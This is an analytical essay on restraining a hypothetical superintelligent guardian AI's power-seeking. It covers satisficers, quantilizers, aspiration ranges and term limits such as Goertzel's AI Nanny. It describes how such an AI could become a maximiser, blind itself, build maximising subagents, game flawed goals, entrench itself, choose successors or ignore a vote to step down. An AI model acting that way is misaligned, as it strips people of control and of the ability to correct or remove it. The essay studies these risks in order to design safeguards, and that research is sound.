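Caps and charges restrict what a guardian may hold. Designers could instead ask less of it, so that at some point it has no reason to seek more power. A mandate can limit how much human choice the guardian must provide, how certain it must be of providing it, and how long it has the job. Limiting one of these does little good if another is unlimited.

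It also matters whether a limit gives the guardian a reason to prefer less power once it has done enough, or only leaves it free to stop.

### How much is enough, and how certain?

In the lever example's milder version, with controls that obey humans, taking *k* controls gives people 5 + 0.5*k* expected bits. A guardian that must provide at least 5 bits doesn't need to take anything. A floor of 6 bits requires two controls, and a floor of 9 requires eight. The same floors demand different amounts of power when the threat is worse:

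| What the mandate requires | Safety starts at 50%, +5 points per control | Safety starts at 20%, +16 points per control | Safety starts at 20%, +5 points per control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 expected bits | 0 controls | 2 controls | 6 controls |
| 6 expected bits | 2 controls | 3 controls | 8 controls |
| 9 expected bits | 8 controls | 5 controls | Impossible |
| 95% safety | 9 controls | 5 controls | Impossible |

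A low floor doesn't guarantee a weak guardian. Even if people chose 5 bits because it required the guardian to take nothing, the guardian would take six controls once the danger grew. If it couldn't reach the floor at all, its obvious fallback would be to get as close as possible, which means taking every control.

The floor of 6 expected bits also allows a 40% chance of catastrophe, because with obedient controls people end up with either all ten bits or none. Most people would want better odds, but a 95% chance of safety requires nine controls in the milder version, and anything stricter requires all ten.

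Suppose the designers set a floor of 6 bits and tell the guardian to make it as likely as possible that people stay above it. The guardian takes all ten controls, just as it would with a floor of 1 bit or 9. Limiting how many bits count as enough has no effect, because the guardian must still be as certain as possible that people stay above the floor.

### Ten paperclips and a recount

Bostrom illustrated this point with an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*, explains that once the AI has apparently made ten, it always gains more by becoming surer of the count than by stopping. If the first count leaves a 1% chance of error and each recount cuts that chance by nine tenths, it falls to 0.1%, then 0.01%, but never to zero. With no other goal, the AI might keep building better counting equipment.

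The argument assumes that the AI maximises its chance of success, that another check always helps a little, and that checking has no downside the AI cares about. Changing the first assumption is enough to defeat the argument. An AI that only had to be 99% sure could stop checking after one count. Downsides may also stop the AI from checking further, since turning a city into counting equipment would provoke people, who might take the paperclips away.

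An AI guarding human options has far more to check than one making ten paperclips. It can never be certain that nobody has a hidden laboratory, but each search would reduce the doubt a little. If it must maximise certainty, it always has a reason to watch people more closely. But if its measure of human options counts the harm that surveillance does, it also has a reason to stop, which the paperclip maker lacks.

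One reader of the guide suggested asking for ten paperclips "without killing people or otherwise disturbing or destroying the world". The reader argued that an AI that couldn't understand that condition probably couldn't understand "make 10 paperclips" either. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* offers some support for this. In it, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A model like that would presumably also know when to stop counting paperclips. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do with real power. Also, a guardian that watched everyone to prevent a plague would be following its instructions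 much more closely than an AI that gave people tumours in order to cure cancer.

### Would a satisficer stay satisfied?

In the milder version, a satisficer with a floor of 6 bits would accept any number of controls from two to ten. If it picked one of those nine numbers at random, it would take six controls on average and all ten one time in nine. If it instead picked at random among the 1,013 acceptable sets of controls, it would take all ten only one time in 1,013. If it were required to take as few controls as possible, it would take two.

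The floor is the same in all three cases. It removes the guardian's reason to take a third control but gives it no reason to leave that control alone, so any restraint has to come from how the guardian chooses among acceptable plans.

Stuart Armstrong raised a further worry in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His satisficer has a target for expected utility. If the target is nine paperclips, for instance, a 90% chance of having made ten is enough. If the satisficer can rewrite its own program, it can reach the target by turning into a maximiser with the same goal, which would do at least as well in expectation. It may do this if rewriting itself is easier than working out a good plan, leaving the planning to the maximiser.

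The argument assumes that the agent can easily rewrite itself, that nobody penalises it for being a maximiser, and that no rule forbids the change. Several readers also pointed out that the title claims more than the argument establishes. A satisficer that already expects to reach its target would accept becoming a maximiser, but it has no need to change and would also accept staying as it is.

BruceyB, a commenter, gave an example in which a satisficer misses its target if it stays a satisficer. Sally needs an expected total of at least nine paperclips, and she enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for ten and so expect exactly nine, which is why Sally rewrites herself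 as one. She wouldn't have to if she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, but she would then be committing to the same strategy a maximiser would follow.

Much of the trouble comes from setting the target in expected utility. Another reader noted that such a satisficer would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which averages ten. A guardian with a floor of 9 expected bits might similarly accept a plan that gave people a 1% chance of 1,000 bits and a 99% chance of none. Designers can prevent this by capping the measure before taking the average. With a cap of ten bits, the gamble is worth 0.1 bits on average and falls below the floor. But an agent that maximises a capped measure is still a maximiser, and Armstrong expected it to count its paperclips obsessively, much like Bostrom's paperclip maximiser.

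Someone else proposed requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the target after reaching it. Armstrong replied that the agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it got there, so that no new information could lower its estimate. This would be a serious fault in a guardian, because it would have a reason to stop looking for threats once it judged that people were safe.

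Even a satisficer that leaves its own program alone might build a maximising subagent, which could go on gathering resources after the satisficer had reached its threshold. A reader suggested in reply that a satisficer might make only modest demands, because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. But a guardian that could easily defeat everyone would have less reason to limit its demands.

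Satisficers can also tend to seek power without changing, by Turner and Tadepalli's counting argument. Suppose their Pac-Man accepts any outcome worth at least 5 and picks at random between the two that qualify. It never aims for the best outcome, but it survives two times in three, averaged over the six ways of assigning the utilities to the ghost and the two fruits.

This tendency doesn't predict what a satisficer with one chosen goal will do, and it depends on the agent choosing outcomes by their utility alone. A strong bias towards ordinary behaviour would partly protect a guardian from it.

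### Quantilizers: picking from the best ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out how to add such a bias. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her proposal, the quantilizer. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those people might take in the same situation, weighted by how likely people are to take each one. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its original weight.

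Keeping only a fraction *q* of the weight can make an action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before:

chance that the quantilizer picks an action ≤ (its ordinary chance) / *q*.

The same limit applies to expected harm of any kind, including kinds the designers never thought of. The expected harm from a quantilizer with *q* = 1% is at most 100 times that from ordinary behaviour.

A guardian might choose among plans of the kind that civil defence officials would propose. In one plan in a million, it permanently seizes every control and people lose all ten bits. A maximiser will always pick this plan if it has the highest score. A 1% quantilizer picks it at most once in 10,000 choices, so the expected loss is at most 0.001 bits, compared with 0.00001 for the officials. The quantilizer can still do much better than a typical official because it always chooses from the top 1% of plans.

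MIRI suggests this could also answer Armstrong's worry. If people in the guardian's position almost never hand their decisions to a maximiser, the quantilizer will rarely do so either, no matter how well that would work.

The guarantee is weaker for a guardian that keeps making decisions. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the guardian chose a new plan every day for ten years, a risk of 1 in 10,000 each time would add up to about 31%. The risk is even greater if a seizure of power can be split into steps. Suppose it takes three steps and an official would take each one time in 100, so that officials would take all three only once in a million. If each step falls in the top 1%, a quantilizer that chooses one step at a time can take all three with certainty. Choosing the whole sequence at once restores the limit of 1 in 10,000, but the guardian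 would then have to plan years of work in a single decision.

Quantilizing also limits a necessary seizure of power as much as a disastrous one. If the only way to stop a pathogen were a plan that officials would propose once in a million times, the guardian would choose it at most once in 10,000. Quantilizing restrains what the guardian does, but the guardian still ranks the seizure highest, and a later version with a smaller *q* would be more likely to choose it.

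A little experimental evidence comes from Carey (2019), *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, which gave agents flawed goals in three simple games. In video pinball, for example, an agent that maximised the score trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. Carey trained quantilizers on recordings of people playing, and they did better than the maximisers in all three games, judged by what the designers wanted. But imitating the recordings did somewhat better than quantilizing in two of the games, including pinball. In the third, where a one-legged robot had to hop forward, a quantilizer clearly beat imitation, but only at *q* = 1%.

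Carey also found that the guarantee is useful only when there is a limit to how far the stated goal can understate an action's true value. If the goal can leave out unlimited benefits as well as unlimited costs, people can demonstrate behaviour that is good on average even though the actions that score best on the goal are terrible. A guardian's measure of options could easily leave out both benefits and costs. Nobody has recordings of people protecting humanity with the abilities of a superintelligence, so it isn't clear what the guardian's ordinary behaviour would be. Training is another obstacle. One contributor to a discussion on Forethought's newsletter called how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

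### Aiming for a range instead of a maximum

A floor sets no upper limit on success. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, let people set both lower and upper limits. Their agent uses several measures of what happens, without combining them into one score, and is given an aspiration, which is a range of acceptable values for the measures' expected totals. For example, someone who wants ten pieces of fruit can ask for any mix of apples and oranges that adds up to ten and costs at most one euro apiece.

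Before acting, the agent works out which totals it can achieve. At each step it can consider any action. If that action would make the expected total too high, the agent gives some probability to another action that lowers the total, then adjusts its aspiration for the next step. Dima and colleagues prove that this method always meets the aspiration if it was achievable at the start. The proof assumes a complete and correct model of a finite world in which no state ever recurs, and these conditions would be hard to meet when modeling human society.

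The guarantee also concerns averages, which can undermine a guardian's restraint. Suppose people ask for exactly 6 expected bits in the milder lever example, and for at most three controls on average. Taking two controls satisfies both conditions. Taking all ten one time in five and none otherwise also satisfies them, since it gives 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 expected bits and an average of two controls.

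Dima and colleagues describe a type of aspiration that avoids this, whose measures are the probabilities of particular events. People could require at least a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe and at most a 1% chance that the guardian ever holds more than three controls. The guardian can meet both requirements by taking two controls, and it can no longer choose a strategy that takes all ten with a 20% probability.

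The agent still has many acceptable plans to choose from, and Dima and colleagues suggest using that freedom to make it safer. One of their criteria is disordering potential, which they link loosely to power-seeking. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it broke down or wanted to cause disorder. In a world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of different courses of events the agent could bring about. If a guardian could set each of its controls once, two controls would give it 2 bits of disordering potential and ten would give it 10. A guardian that preferred a lower figure would have a reason to take two controls instead of ten, which the floor alone didn't give it.

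Dima and colleagues advise against minimising disordering potential outright, because pushing any single measure to its extreme could cause unexpected harm. They would instead choose actions at random, favouring those with lower potential, because they think a random adequate action is unlikely to be "special in a harmful way". This is reasonable when most adequate actions are harmless, but less reassuring if a floor is so high that nearly every plan that meets it requires a lot of power.

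The paper reports encouraging early results from training its agents by trial and error instead of calculating their behaviour from a known model. These results cover only the case of a single measure, and they test whether the method works, not whether it prevents power-seeking. Heitzig, one of the paper's four authors, has since worked with Potham on an objective that maximises human power softly, without an upper limit. In the Forethought discussion, the contributor contrasted quantilizers with AIs that are averse to risk because each extra gain is worth less to them. That aversion might dissuade an AI that wants resources for itself from gambling on a takeover. But a guardian averse to risks to people could seek more control, since that may look like the safer choice.

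### Caring for ten years or serving for ten years

Time limits are attractive because much of power's value lies in the future. Suppose a guardian can build a monitoring network that takes 1 bit of options from people in the first year and gives them an extra 0.1 bits in every later year. At a discount factor of 0.99 per year, the later gains are worth 0.1 × 0.99 / 0.01 = 9.9 bits, so the guardian builds the network. At 0.9, they are worth only 0.9 bits, so it doesn't build it.

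Discounting therefore makes slow investments in power less attractive, as *Superintelligence 12* also notes. It has less effect on power the guardian can gain quickly. A network that made up for its initial losses within a month would be worthwhile at either rate, and a superintelligence might find many such opportunities. Discounting also makes the guardian care less about people in the future. At 0.9, a bit of human choice in 50 years counts for about half of one percent of a bit today.

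A fixed term makes the cut-off sharp, but "a ten-year mandate" is ambiguous. The guardian might care only about what happens in those ten years, or it might care about the future indefinitely but have authority to act for only ten years.

| | It cares only about the ten years | It cares about later years but must step down |
|---|---|---|
| Slow projects | Abandons any that won't pay off in time | Starts them if others can finish them |
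| Harm that appears after the term | Ignores it | Tries to prevent it |
| A successor | Has no reason to build one | Wants one that will continue its work |
| An emergency near the end | Ignores it if the harm comes later | Wants to stay |

A guardian of the first type wouldn't build the monitoring network, because nine years of gains total only 0.9 bits. It also has no use for power in the eleventh year. The time limit reduces its incentive to entrench itself. It also stops the endless recount, because nothing the guardian learns after the deadline can improve its result.

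But a time limit may make the guardian rush dangerously. Training doctors and equipping clinics might protect a country from epidemics within twelve years, while seizing its laboratories would work in one. Only the seizure would work before the guardian's deadline. And in its last year, the guardian would give people one more bit even if they lost five bits in every year that followed. Designers could add a penalty based on the state in which it leaves the world, but the guardian would then care about the future again, at least through that penalty.

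The other type avoids this recklessness, but its deadline doesn't reduce its reasons for wanting power. The deadline could even add one, since the guardian would want to shape the world before it lost the chance. It might write its preferences into laws that are hard to repeal, or choose a successor that shares its aims. Training it to be neutral, in Thornley's sense, about how long it runs could remove its reason to delay the end of its term, but it might still care about what it leaves behind.

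I think the better combination is a guardian that cares about the future and serves for a limited time, provided somebody else can enforce the deadline. If nobody can, the guardian may step down at the deadline but doesn't have to.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described a temporary guardian in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012). The singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence advances too fast for people to follow. Goertzel's AI Nanny would be only somewhat more intelligent than humans, but it would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technology and help end disease and scarcity while people worked out how to go further safely.

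Goertzel's proposed AI would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, from rapidly increasing its own intelligence, and from doing things that most people would oppose if they knew about them in advance. It would also have to give up control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

The time limit doesn't reduce the Nanny's power while it serves. Goertzel thought it would need surveillance and robots to do its job, so it would be dominant from the start. A 200-year term would also deter few investments in power. The monitoring network that sacrifices 1 bit would return 19.9 bits over that time. The limits on the Nanny's intelligence and conduct restrain it more than the time limit does.

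The successor is a bigger difficulty, because Goertzel's plan ends with a stronger AI in charge, and people would get their controls back only if that AI chose to return them. The Nanny must also suppress technologies that threaten its work, which for most of its term would include any more intelligent AI. At some point it has to stop treating its possible replacement as a threat and start preparing to obey it. If the Nanny decides when that point has come, it chooses the next ruler, but if the handover date is simply fixed, it might have to hand over to a system that nobody has properly tested.

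Returning power to people would avoid the need to trust a second AI, but people would have to be ready. In the milder lever example, a guardian with all ten controls gives people 10 expected bits. If it returns them all with nothing else changed, safety drops back to 50% and people lose 5 bits. A guardian that cared about the years after its term would then have a strong reason to stay. If people had meanwhile built defences that kept them 95% safe on their own, they would lose only half a bit. As with Heitzig and Potham's robot, a guardian that had taught people to manage alone would have less reason to stay.

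A condition such as "until humanity is ready" could extend the guardian's mandate forever, even though it sounds safer than a date. If the guardian judges readiness, it can always find another danger, just as the paperclip maker can find another reason to count. It might also have neglected to prepare people. Outside judges could get simpler evidence by switching the guardian off for a month each year and checking whether people kept the power stations running, detected a simulated outbreak and settled a dispute between two states. These trials would carry some risk, but they would reveal dependence on the guardian while there was still time to correct it.

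The guardian could also return its controls in stages, perhaps one a year, starting with the ones people would need to switch it off or stop it from taking others back. If it refused to return the second, people would be warned while they already held the first. A single handover on the last day would give them no such warning.

A deadline is hardest to keep in an emergency. If a pathogen appeared a week before the Nanny's term ended, most people would probably want the Nanny to stay, and holding to a strict date could be disastrous. But a guardian that could extend its own term whenever it saw an emergency would have no real deadline. Designers could let it report the danger but have its authority end unless several independent bodies renewed it for a fixed period. The renewal could cover only the powers needed for that emergency, so that an extension to fight a pathogen wouldn't also extend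 the guardian's control of the army.

The bodies would still depend on the guardian for much of what they knew about the danger, and people who had relied on it for two centuries might renew its term every time. If the guardian commands every robot and watches every building, it can also ignore a vote against renewal. People would need enough controls of their own to make it step down, and the guardian would have to leave those controls alone for its whole term, even in emergencies when taking them would make everyone safer.
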